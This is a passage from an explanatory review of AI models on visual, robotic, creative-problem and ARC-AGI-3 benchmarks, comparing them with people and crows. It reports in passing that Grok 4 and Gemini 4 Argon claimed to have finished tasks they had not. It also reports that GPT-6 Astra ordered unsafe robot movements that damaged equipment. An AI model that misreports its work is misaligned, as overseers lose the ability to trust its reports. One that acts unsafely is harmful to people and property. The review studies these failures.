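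ActiveVision is too early to include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. In *BlenderWorld* (2026), a newer test that does include GPT-6 Astra, agents build three-dimensional scenes from real-world references. GPT-6 Astra came first, with an overall score of 79.9, but met every requirement on only 42.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 came second, scoring 73.0 overall and meeting every requirement on 25.6%. Building these scenes is more like a designer's work than a task for a small child, and the agents can look at their work as often as they like to check it, so a model might do well on this test and still be unable to follow a rope.

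### Looking round a simulated home

People don't always beat AI models on easy visual tasks. *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores a simulated home and generates questions about what it finds there. The researchers gave 848 of these questions, called the TEA-Test, to seven people and eight models, most from 2025.

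| Task | People | Best model on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 74% | 42% |
| Saying whether an object is in view | 62% | 50% |
| Marking where an object is (overlap with the correct box) | 49% | 44% |
| Counting real objects | 85% | 82% |
| Counting patterns | 80% | 79% |
| Identifying the relationship between objects | 89% | 94% |
| Counting objects in mirrors | 83% | 98% |

The models were furthest behind at naming objects, which is surprising because specialised networks had caught up with people at labelling photographs ten years earlier. He and colleagues also count marking an object's position as a task where people are far ahead, but the large gap they report is between people and the worst model. The best model was only about five points behind. The table also slightly favours the models because it uses the best score among the eight on each task.

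Counting objects in mirrors was the one task on which people did worse than every model. Some people later said they had overlooked the word "mirror" and counted the objects in the room. Most of the scenes had no mirror, so the right answer was often zero, and a model could score well by taking the question literally. The result reflects how people read instructions more than how they see. Their mistake resembles the models' mistake with the five-legged cat, since both gave an answer that would have been right in a more usual case.

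Mirrors also caused the models trouble. He and colleagues had two older models, GPT-4o and o1, try to walk to an object in the simulated home within ten steps. GPT-4o reached it on 62% of attempts and o1 on 38%. GPT-4o sometimes headed for the object's reflection, while o1 often moved away from an object it had already spotted.

### Why do models fail at these tests?

Unfamiliar conditions partly explain the failures. Language models in the Animal-AI arena had to steer a rolling ball by writing scripts, so their poor results there are understandable. Unfamiliarity may also explain why models did far better on the TEA-Test's questions about how objects are related than on its questions about whether an object is in the viewer's sight. According to He and colleagues, the first kind is common in the models' training and the second is not. But it is hard to see KidVis and ActiveVision as unfair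 in this way, because vision-language models are built to take a picture with a question, and the questions are simple.

That leaves two explanations for the failures in ActiveVision. The model may lose the necessary detail when it converts the picture into numbers, or it may have the detail but lack the skill to go back and look for it. Zhang and colleagues favour the second. Their evidence is that extra reasoning barely helps, and that agents often fail to notice obvious errors in their own work. In one maze, an agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path and drew a route through it. The agent looked at the drawing, described the route as never crossing a hedge, and gave the wrong answer.

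Lost detail would also explain this. The agent's drawing is another picture that the model has to convert into numbers in the same way, so a route through a hedge could be as hard to make out there as in the original. More reasoning can't recover information the model never received. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could give a model the rope's exact coordinates instead of a picture. A model that could then follow the rope would have the skill but not be getting enough detail from the picture, while one that still failed would lack the skill, or at least be unable to use it on coordinates.

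Claude Fable 5 improved from three correct answers to 43, which shows that these models can often work out a suitable procedure for a visual problem. They did best where a program could cut out a shape and measure it. They did badly at tracing, where GPT-5.5 still solved only one of 25 questions and Fable 5 solved ten, and no agent correctly counted the loops in a tangle. Using programs instead of looking was also slow, taking 12 to 15 minutes per question and costing between $2.74 and $7.63.

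ActiveVision supports the reversal account more than any other evidence so far. Following a rope by eye is about as easy as a task can be for a person, yet models that do very well at programming failed at it. The task is also closed, with a single correct answer, so the simplest form of the narrowness account wrongly predicts success. The strongest form of the creativity account also wrongly predicts success, because following a rope doesn't require a new method.

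The reversal account does not explain as well why AI does better on some tasks that are easy for people than on others. People can easily name an object in a room and see that a lamp is behind a chair, but the best models scored 32 points below people on the first task and slightly above them on the second.

The amended narrowness account, which also considers what the training covered, could still be right. People seldom write captions that list every point along a rope, so models have probably had little practice at this. ActiveVision's program can generate unlimited new pictures with the answers attached, so a network could be trained on a million of them to test this explanation. Lack of practice would be the likely cause if the network learned to follow ropes, but not if it still got lost after the first step or two.

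## How well do machines handle everyday physical work?

Physical work such as clearing a table requires moving things as well as seeing them, and each movement changes the scene for the next one. By October 2026, general-purpose models could use robot arms to do many simple jobs on a test bench, though slowly, and specially trained robots could do some of the jobs they had practised. There was still little evidence that any robot could do ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home.

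### Two ways to pick up a bowl

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that can control a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn from demonstrations. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 42 simulated and 18 real tasks for two-armed robots. Operators demonstrated each real task 100 times by moving a separate pair of mechanical arms by hand while the robot's own arms copied them. Three cameras filmed the scene, and the system recorded the arms' positions 25 times a second.

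The model is trained much like a language model, except that it learns to predict the operator's next movements instead of the next word. Once trained, it receives the latest pictures, the positions of the arms and an instruction such as "stack the bowls". It outputs a short stretch of movement, the robot carries it out, and the cycle repeats. If the operators always picked up bowls by pinching the rim, the model will tend to do the same, even though nobody told it that the bowls are too wide for the gripper.

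A general-purpose model with no robot training can also control a robot by issuing commands one at a time. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, gave models an instruction, a description of the robot and pictures from three cameras. A command to an arm gives the gripper's position as three numbers, its angles as three more, and how far open it should be as a number from 0 to 1. Ordinary geometry software calculates the joint angles that will put the gripper there, and a safety check limits how far the arm can move at once. The model then gets new pictures and chooses its next command.

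The commands for picking up a bowl might look like this, with the angles left out. The distances are invented, but the gripper reading is typical of the trials.

| Command | Forward, left, up (cm) | Gripper | What the model gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move above the rim | 40, 10, 20 | 1 | A picture with the gripper 2 cm too far left |
| Correct this and go down | 40, 8, 5 | 1 | A picture with one finger on each side of the bowl's wall |
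| Close the gripper | 40, 8, 5 | 0 | A gripper reading of 0.03 |
| Lift | 40, 8, 20 | 0 | A picture with the bowl in the air |

The third step is harder than it looks because the wall of the bowl is so thin that the gripper gives about the same reading whether it has caught the bowl or closed on nothing. The only reliable check is to lift the gripper and see whether the bowl comes with it. The stronger models in the trials did this consistently, while the weaker ones often misread the gripper's reading and wasted commands trying to grip a bowl they were already holding.

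### Robots on tasks they have practised

Chen and colleagues tested ten vision-language-action and similar models on the 18 real tasks, giving each model ten trials per task. They kept the lighting and camera positions constant and returned the objects to recorded starting positions before every trial. The best model, π0.5, completed 12.8% of its 180 trials. Human operators controlling the same arms completed all of their trials.

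Stacking bowls was one of the easier tasks. A model called InternVLA-A1 managed it in seven trials out of ten and π0.5 in six. None of the ten models ever plugged in a charger. The human operators never failed at any task, which shows that the arms were capable of all of them. Each operator had spent more than 1,500 hours controlling robots this way, so a beginner might not do as well. Most people could do these tasks easily with their own hands.

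These results are hard to explain with the simple narrowness account. A physical task can hardly be narrower than one with a standard table, fixed lighting and 100 demonstrations of exactly that job, yet the models usually failed. On the amended account, they may have failed for lack of practice, since 100 demonstrations is very little next to AlphaZero's millions of games, and robot data is scarce in general. But more data has not solved the problem so far. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of robot movement, and the model still completed only 13.9% of RoboDojo's simulated tasks.

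### Robots in changed settings

If AI succeeds only at narrow tasks, robots should also do worse when the setting changes. To test this in simulation, Chen and colleagues changed the background, the lighting and the objects the robot had to handle, and scattered up to 25 irrelevant objects on the table. The models had trained mostly on demonstrations from the standard scene, but also on 100 recordings of other, simpler tasks in varied scenes.

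Two other groups ran similar comparisons on real robots. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) includes results for ACT, a fairly old method for learning from demonstrations. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares VLAct, a model given extra general training before it learned its tasks, with a model that did not get that training. Its figures in the table show the share of steps completed in jobs with several steps, such as cleaning a table. Some of the changed tests replaced every object with a kind the robot hadn't trained on, such as a toy chicken.

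| Model | Test | Familiar setting | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | RoboDojo, simulated, partial-credit score | 22.0 | 1.6 |
| π0.5 | RoboDojo, simulated, partial-credit score | 20.9 | 5.8 |
| ACT | VLA-REPLICA, real, trials completed | 18% | 8% |
| Without extra general training | Beyond Data Scaling, real, steps completed | 73.3% | 47.5% |
| VLAct | Beyond Data Scaling, real, steps completed | 86.6% | 82.5% |

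Nearly all of the 30 models that Chen and colleagues tested in simulation lost most of their score in the changed scenes. The narrowness account predicts this gap, but the reversal account gives no reason to expect it, since a new tablecloth doesn't make a task harder for people. VLAct shows that the gap can be small, though its developers reported the result themselves, from only ten trials of each task. The result still fits the earlier evidence from CLIP that broad training helps a system handle unusual views.

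Training on a task doesn't guarantee success, however. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), the robot-control model π0.5 averaged a 24% success rate on tasks it had not trained on. On tasks it had trained on, its success rate ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to 0% for putting cups on a holder. Something other than familiarity must explain that range, perhaps how precisely the robot has to move.

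Self-driving cars show how much developers can gain by restricting the setting. Driving is partly open-ended, but most adults find it routine once they have learned it. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. The cars stay within areas the company has already mapped in detail, so they don't have to work out the layout of each junction from scratch. A person who learns to drive in one town can drive in another the same day without this preparation.

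Self-driving cars count against the reversal account because they perform a routine human skill in real traffic. They are only partly a success at an open-ended task, since their maps remove some of the uncertainty but not all of it, and a child may still run into the road. Maps would be harder to use for housework, because one city map serves a whole fleet of cars, while every home would need its own and people move their belongings every day.

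### Fetching the butter

Some companies combine the two ways of controlling a robot. A language model decides what to do next, and a vision-language-action model controls the movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the language model, on a small wheeled robot with no arm. The model could make the robot drive, turn, take photographs, go to a point on a map and send messages to people.

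Sharrock and colleagues tested how well AI models could control a robot to deliver butter to someone in an office. They split the job into five smaller tasks, such as finding the parcels by the door and working out which contained butter, and added the whole delivery as a sixth. Each of six models tried every task five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 40% of its runs. Three people who controlled the robot remotely with the same tools averaged 95%, although they didn't know the tasks or the building beforehand.

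| Task | Average of the six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the parcels | 63% | 100% |
| Pick out the one with butter | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 27% | 100% |

Sharrock and colleagues sorted the failures into five kinds: misusing tools, misjudging space, missing social cues, misreading pictures and making small movements badly. On the route-planning task, the robot could travel at most four metres at a time, and the models kept choosing points on a straight line to the destination, even when walls were in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the destination in three of its five runs, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because failed attempts had let the robot drift round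 the corner. Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter and left for its charging dock six seconds later.

The robot had no arm, so clumsy handling can't explain these failures. The tasks didn't require a new method either, so the failures also count against the strongest form of the creativity account. But each model had only five runs at each task, and all six models are now at least a year old. A version of Gemini trained specially for reasoning about robots scored 27%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that kind of training had not fixed the problem by then.

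### General-purpose models with arms

Three 2026 papers tested newer general-purpose models on simulated robot-arm tasks. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on tasks from RoboDojo. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* tested the same model on tasks that depend on memory, such as keeping count or tracking an object. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues introduced the Embodied Agent Arena, which includes 182 pass-or-fail handling tasks from 13 existing collections.

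Two groups used real robot arms. Leet and colleagues tested nine models on six of RoboDojo's tasks, with 20 trials of each. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, tried eight versions of five tasks, including folding a towel and throwing an object at a target.

| Study | Arms | Attempts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated | 2,100 | 22.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
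| *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* | Simulated | 800 | 92.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Huang and colleagues | Simulated | 182 per model | 47.8% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Leet and colleagues | Real | 120 per model and setting | 48.4 out of 100, with partial credit (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Jia and colleagues | Real | Eight versions of five tasks | At least 80% in seven of the eight (GPT-6 Astra) |

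Part of this variation comes from how much time and how many commands the models were allowed. In the memory tests, the simulator paused while GPT-6 Astra chose what to do, and the model scored slightly above a human reference of 90.5%, though the people had used different controls. Jia and colleagues let it write programs to move the arms, and a task could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leet and colleagues allowed only 40 commands in each trial. They think allowing more would almost certainly have raised the completion rates, because the models could usually identify the next step and a way to recover from a mistake.

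The type of task matters too. GPT-6 Astra outscored all 40 trained models on RoboDojo's public leaderboard, though human experts had averaged 76% on the same set of tasks. Its lead came largely from tasks for which the trained models had seen no demonstrations. It completed 31% of these, while none of the nine highest-ranked trained models completed more than 4.3%. On tasks that needed precise movements, it managed 4%, compared with 20% for the best trained model. Unlike the trained models, GPT-6 Astra also had a written description of each task and how it was scored.

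Building a tower of blocks, a problem Minsky's students worked on for years, was among GPT-6 Astra's worst tasks. It succeeded in 2% of attempts, while the best trained model succeeded in 79%. In one attempt, GPT-6 Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

GPT-6 Astra handled changes to its task better than the Atari programs did. Zhang and colleagues retested it on eight pick-up problems it had already solved. It solved all eight when they turned the camera pictures upside down, six when they mirrored the pictures left to right, and three when they added a random error averaging 10 centimetres to every movement. Eight problems is a small sample, however.

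On real arms, the most encouraging result was for stacking bowls. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon each succeeded in at least 70% of their trials, and the other four models in at most 25%. The best trained model on RoboDojo also stacked bowls in 70% of trials, but after 100 demonstrations, while the general-purpose models had none. The two groups used different robots and time limits, so the comparison is only rough.

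The general-purpose models did worse than π0.5 at standing bottles upright. None of them stood up both bottles in any of 180 trials, whereas π0.5 had completed its version of the task in five of ten. Leet and colleagues admit that their set-up made the task unusually hard, because the bottles were almost out of the arms' reach and the grippers could tilt only a little. They also say that the models often failed to find a strategy that suited the robot's limits, so a lack of creativity may have contributed to the failures.

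Gemini 4 Argon's score of 48.4 out of 100 includes credit for partly finished tasks. A trial earned points for each stage the robot reached, even if it later undid its work, and full completion was fairly rare. GPT-6 Astra graded the videos, including those of its own trials. Leet and colleagues calculate that the record score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. That is very fast progress, but it covers only about three months, and the score can double at most once more before it reaches the maximum.

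Claude Opus 5.5's score of 47.8% in the Embodied Agent Arena measures completed tasks, with one attempt at each. The simulators often supplied functions that locate objects or plan movements, so the model didn't have to do all of this work itself. Long jobs were still difficult. In one collection of ten jobs, each with five goals to reach in order, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the first goal in seven or eight jobs but the third in only four. Sometimes a robot dropped a block and had to fetch it again before continuing.

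The Arena also has a set of planning tasks, eight of which require the model to make a simulated body sit on a piece of furniture. All ten models failed all eight. In one attempt, Gemini 4 Argon walked up to a couch, gave the command to sit, reported that it was seated and stopped, but the simulator's check showed that it was not.

### Housework

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, that general-purpose AI could not yet work with robotic parts to do "basic physical tasks such as housework". They reported that most experts agreed about housework. The best vision-language-action models, including π0.5, could follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled place, they wrote, but still did badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events. The evidence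 they cite for π0.5 comes from the company that built it.

Part of this judgement is now out of date. General-purpose models with no robot training have since done basic physical tasks, stacking bowls and folding towels with real robot arms. But the researchers chose the tasks, laid out the objects and reset everything after each trial. In a house, the robot would have to move from one job to the next and pick up anything it knocked over.

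Robots trained for kitchens have the same difficulty with longer jobs, even in simulation. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a model that succeeded in 78.1% of attempts at mostly single-step tasks, such as opening a drawer or closing the fridge. On tasks with several steps, its success rate ranged from 90% for scrubbing a cutting board to 6% for packing identical lunches. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* averaged 57.4% across the same collection of kitchen tasks. These figures come from the models' developers.

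Machines are also far too slow and expensive for practical use. In trials by Leet and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at its fastest setting averaged 1.1 minutes and $4.51 per completed stage. Putting three objects in a safe and closing the lid counts as four stages, so at that rate it would take more than four minutes and cost about $18. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.38 per stage but took about four times as long.

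A robot in a home would also have to be safe around people. Zhang and colleagues began testing GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms but stopped after it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements. Some of these damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt. The researchers thought it understood the tasks more reliably than it could carry them out safely, although they had too few trials to measure this.

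## Can AI systems find a new method when the known ones fail?

A robot that can't grip a bottle, or an agent whose experiments have all failed, has to try something else. According to the creativity account, this is where machines fall short. But "creative problem-solving" covers both switching methods when one fails and finding a method that is new to the solver, and a solver can do one without the other. A woman locked out of her house might try the back door, then the windows, then the neighbour who keeps a spare key, all of which she already knew to try. A man might start by pushing back the latch of his front door with a library card, having only just realised that this could work.

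A new result doesn't always require a new method. AlphaGo's move 37 surprised professional players, but AlphaGo found it with the same search it used for every other move.

### A crow and a piece of wire

Animal researchers have argued for years about Betty, a laboratory crow at Oxford who seemed to invent a tool. She was a New Caledonian crow, a species that makes tools from twigs in the wild. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes a test in which Betty and a male crow could use either a hooked wire or a straight one to lift a small bucket of meat out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket.

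The researchers then supplied only straight wire. In nine of ten valid trials, Betty made a hook and got the food. She nearly always tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds. She was unfamiliar with wire, and her only similar experience was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. Weir and colleagues also thought her bending technique would be unlikely to work on natural materials, so it is very unlikely that she brought it from the wild.

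They were wrong about the natural materials. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) watched 18 wild-caught crows make hooked tools from plant stems. Ten of the birds deliberately bent the stems. One wedged its stick upright in a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, just as Betty had done with the wire. Betty lived in the wild until she was caught as a young bird, so she may have been repeating a routine she already knew.

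Rutz and colleagues leave open the possibility that Betty understood something about hooks. *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006) describes a later experiment in which she had to bend or straighten strips of aluminium, a material unfamiliar to her. She developed new ways of bending the strips, and straightened them correctly on four of the five trials that required it. Habit alone would not explain the straightening. But the original experiment lacked a simple control, a task she could solve with a straight wire. If Betty had bent the wire there too, habit would have been the better explanation.

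Inventing a hook is also a different achievement from inventing the movement that makes one. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* counts making a familiar tool from a new material as innovation. By that definition, Betty could have used an old movement and still have had the new idea that the movement would work on wire.

Finding a new method is hard for people as well. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reports that children up to five failed the same task, and that most didn't bend the wire until they were eight. A machine that can't find a new method is therefore not failing at something small children do instinctively.

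### Tools made from parts

A later experiment with the same species had better controls. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018), von Bayern, Danel and colleagues gave eight crows a transparent box with food inside and sticks long enough to push it out. They then replaced the sticks with hollow syringe barrels and thinner rods that fitted inside them, each too short to push the food out on its own.

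Four of the crows joined two pieces and got the food after handling the pieces for four to six minutes. One succeeded on its first attempt, and another after ten failed attempts. The other four kept reaching for the food with pieces that were too short and hardly ever tried to combine them.

The successful birds also made joined tools from new materials, such as drinking straws. To check whether they just liked joining things, the researchers sometimes put the food close enough to reach with a single piece. The crows began with a joined tool in 79% of trials when the food was far away and in 29% when it was near. The difference was statistically clear for only two of the four birds.

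One crow, Mango, later built tools from three and four pieces. At first the tools fell apart, apparently because he had not pushed the pieces together hard enough. Someone who recorded only whether he got the food would have missed that he already had the right idea.

von Bayern and colleagues considered whether the birds might have made their first joined tool by accident, while poking into the hollow pieces to look for food. They thought this unlikely, because the crows concentrated on the box and took each finished tool straight to it. But they admit that the mental process remains "opaque". Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, write that animals appear to innovate only through gradual trial and error. The crow that succeeded at its first attempt is hard to reconcile with that.

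A test for invention should use a problem that familiar methods can't solve, and a solver that doesn't already know the method that can. It should include a version of the problem that doesn't need the new method, to catch solvers that would use it anyway. The experimenter should also check separately that the solver can make the necessary movements. For language models, the hardest part is making sure the method is new to them, because their training text may describe it many times.

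### Unusual uses for ordinary objects

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can solve everyday problems when the usual method is unavailable. It contains 1,683 written problems, such as rolling out dough without a rolling pin, which can be done with a wine bottle. GPT-4 drafted each problem, then ruled out the easy solution and added irrelevant objects. People checked the results and judged 1,306 of the problems solvable. About four-fifths of those required using something for a purpose it wasn't made for.

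On a sample of 323 problems, most of the models got between 35% and 42% right, compared with 65% for a person chosen at random from those who had tried the problem. People judged that 37.5% of GPT-4's answers to the solvable problems were physically impossible. In one case, it proposed lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks.

These results only weakly support the creativity account. GPT-4 did worse than people largely because it kept proposing solutions to problems that had none. When Tian and colleagues collected several answers to each problem, GPT-4 was slightly better than the average person at finding a solution that worked. It did better on gardening, farming and fishing problems, while people did better on household ones, so knowledge evidently mattered as well as ingenuity.

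In the experiment, the best human answer to almost every problem was right, and GPT-4's best answers did not match this. But the human answers came from different people, each with their own experience, while one model produced all the GPT-4 answers. To find out whether a model is less inventive than an individual, researchers would have to ask one person for several different solutions to the same problem.

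A model can vary its wording without varying its method. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) reused the MacGyver problems with a prompt that asked models to be creative and avoid relying on sequences of words from their training text. A model could avoid those sequences and still suggest the most obvious use of a rope. It could also describe a surprising solution in ordinary words.

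The MacGyver models are now three years old, but newer models also have trouble with these problems. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) makes answers easier to check by requiring more detail. The team used a language model to help build a database of about 4,000 objects, listing each object's parts, the properties of those parts, and what the properties make possible, and then generated 14,000 tasks from it. If the task is to open a sealed box without a knife, for example, an answer that suggests a key should also say that the key's tip is hard and sharp enough to cut or prise.

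The ten models tested could often choose a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the exact part and property. They did much worse when the solution depended on a rare use of an object. Performance soon stopped improving with model size, and the GPT-5 models, which are strong at logical reasoning, found fewer new uses than Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

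Qian and colleagues also raised the models' temperature, a setting that makes less likely words come up more often, to get more varied answers. This helped very little. More varied answers are not necessarily better ideas. Telling models to reason in careful steps also brought only small gains. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, it improved the physical details of the answers but made them less creative.

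This benchmark may be too strict. The program that generated the tasks started from a solution and worked backwards to a problem, so a model might get no credit for choosing a different part that would also work. But the pattern fits the results from MacGyver, where models also proposed plausible objects but got the physics wrong. These failures look more like poor knowledge of how objects behave than an inability to think of unusual uses.

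### Giving up too early

When a test asks only for a written answer, the solver can't try an idea and find out that it doesn't work. In *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose model controls a simulated one-armed robot and has to gather information before it can finish its task. It might search a kitchen for several objects, tip mugs to read the labels underneath, or open boxes with unfamiliar fastenings. The model signals that it has finished by making the robot press a button, and the program then checks the result.

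The researchers tested five models on 50 versions of each of ten tasks. They also tested the three best models on the separate movements the tasks require, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer. In these separate tests, the robot started in front of its target and the model had all the information it needed. For each failure in the full tasks, the researchers looked for the first mistake the model did not correct.

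| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tasks completed | 23.2% | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| Separate movements completed | 80% | 81% | 72% |
| Failures: never found the information it needed | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Failures: had the information but decided wrongly | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| Failures: chose the right action but carried it out badly | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Failures: disturbed something else | 13% | 7% | 12% |

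The separate tests alone don't show whether movement is the problem. If a task needed six movements in a row, each with an 80% chance of success and no second try, the robot would complete it only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), which is close to GPT-6 Astra's actual result. The analysis of failures is better evidence, because it shows that bad movements caused only about a fifth of them. Some of the weakest movements also went better in the full tasks. GPT-6 Astra opened a drawer or cabinet in half of the separate tests, but opened 90% of those it tried while searching for something.

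The most common failure was that a model stopped looking too early. In more than a quarter of all failures, an object it needed was still inside a drawer, box or other hiding place that it had never opened, though it had usually seen that hiding place at least five times. Some models ran out of their 200 commands before they could look everywhere, but this accounted for only 19% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures and 1% of those of Claude Opus 5.5, which more often gave up by itself.

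Opening another drawer requires no new method. The robot needed to keep using a familiar method or try another one it already had, so these failures show a lack of persistence and variety. One of the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed similarly when it abandoned all its approaches with most of its time left.

Two of the RoboQuest tasks come closer to requiring invention. In one, a chain of sliding bolts locks a box, and some bolts block others. When a cover hides the connections, the only way to find the right order is to try bolts and see what moves. The table compares the versions with and without the cover for chains of the same length.

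| | Connections visible | Connections hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.2% | 60.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 could slide the bolts but had trouble discovering the right order to slide them in. In 12 of 26 failures, it pulled a blocked bolt at least three times without changing its plan, like the unsuccessful crows that kept poking with short sticks. GPT-6 Astra didn't have this trouble, although it needed about 120 commands with the cover and 85 without it.

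The unfamiliar boxes show a similar difference. In separate tests where the instructions explained the fastening, the three models opened the box 90% to 100% of the time. When they had to discover how it worked, GPT-6.1 Sol opened 78% of the boxes it tried, GPT-6 Astra 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 45%. Part of this drop may be because the robot no longer started right in front of the box. The possible actions were familiar, such as pulling, turning or sliding a knob, so success depended on working through the options.

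Training on the same tasks did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained the robot-control model π0.5 on 500 demonstrations of each task, all of which ended in success but included failed tries and further searching. The model completed 2% of the box-with-bolts trials and none of the trials on the other tasks. However, π0.5 keeps no memory of what it has already tried, which makes it hard for it to search a kitchen sensibly.

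### Games without instructions

Memory also mattered in ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the puzzles that Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of one pattern turning into another and has to apply the same rule to a new pattern. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the third version in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players have to find out what their actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and the games get more complicated from level to level.

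The score depends on how many actions the player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for one level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions on a level where the human standard is 10 scores (10/20)², or 25%. With 100 actions it scores 1%. It can't score more than 100% on a level, and later levels count for more. At launch, the human standard for each game came from the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. Squaring the ratio gives little credit for trying everything at random, but it also means that a model with a low score may have completed some levels slowly.

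People solved all 135 games, and at first the models solved almost nothing. The table shows the best-known results with ARC Prize's standard software for connecting a model to the games. The second, third and fourth scores come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the fifth from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | 0.37% |
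| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra also has a much higher score, 99.9%, on the same set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from different software. A model produces a lot of reasoning before each action. The standard software passes on only the notes that the model saves, so the rest is lost by the next action. The other software, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the reasoning from one action to the next and summarises the conversation when it becomes too long.

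Keeping the reasoning greatly improved the results. With reasoning effort set to "high", GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard software and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter, higher than its score at any setting with the standard software. The model could evidently work out the rules of the games, but with the standard software it often lost what it had worked out.

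The standard software treats every company's models alike, so the 62.7% is comparable with the other scores in the table. Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says its own launch coverage did too. But OpenAI had already reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning preserved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9% is fairer for a comparison with people, because human players also keep their memory between moves. Chollet has accepted such settings as legitimate if they were not developed for the test and any customer can use them.

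GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for puzzle skill. On 96% of levels, the model with the adapter and maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. In a game with coloured mechanisms that grow, shrink and turn, it recorded which points on the screen controlled which mechanism, and invented a shorthand for planning sequences of changes. In a different set-up that let it run programs, it wrote a maze solver, then added rules for combat and for predicting the patrols.

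This efficiency is close to what Chollet measures as intelligence, but the score counts only actions within the game, not how much similar material the model was trained on. GPT-6 Astra came out about six months after the games, so its makers had time to prepare it for similar puzzles, even without access to the ones ARC Prize keeps private.

Training on similar games may have helped an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, on ARC-AGI-3. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzles, and found that it improved on Claude Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle before making a move, because the puzzle used common game mechanics. On another puzzle, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games,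 though his puzzles can't show what training data Anthropic used.

### New results in mathematics

Nobody can train a model on the solution to an unsolved problem. OpenAI's models have produced some results of this kind while doing badly at ARC-AGI-3. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI recalls being puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credits with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. This old conjecture about networks of points and lines states that in any network where cutting a single line never splits off a part, one can choose a list of loops that together run along every line exactly twice.

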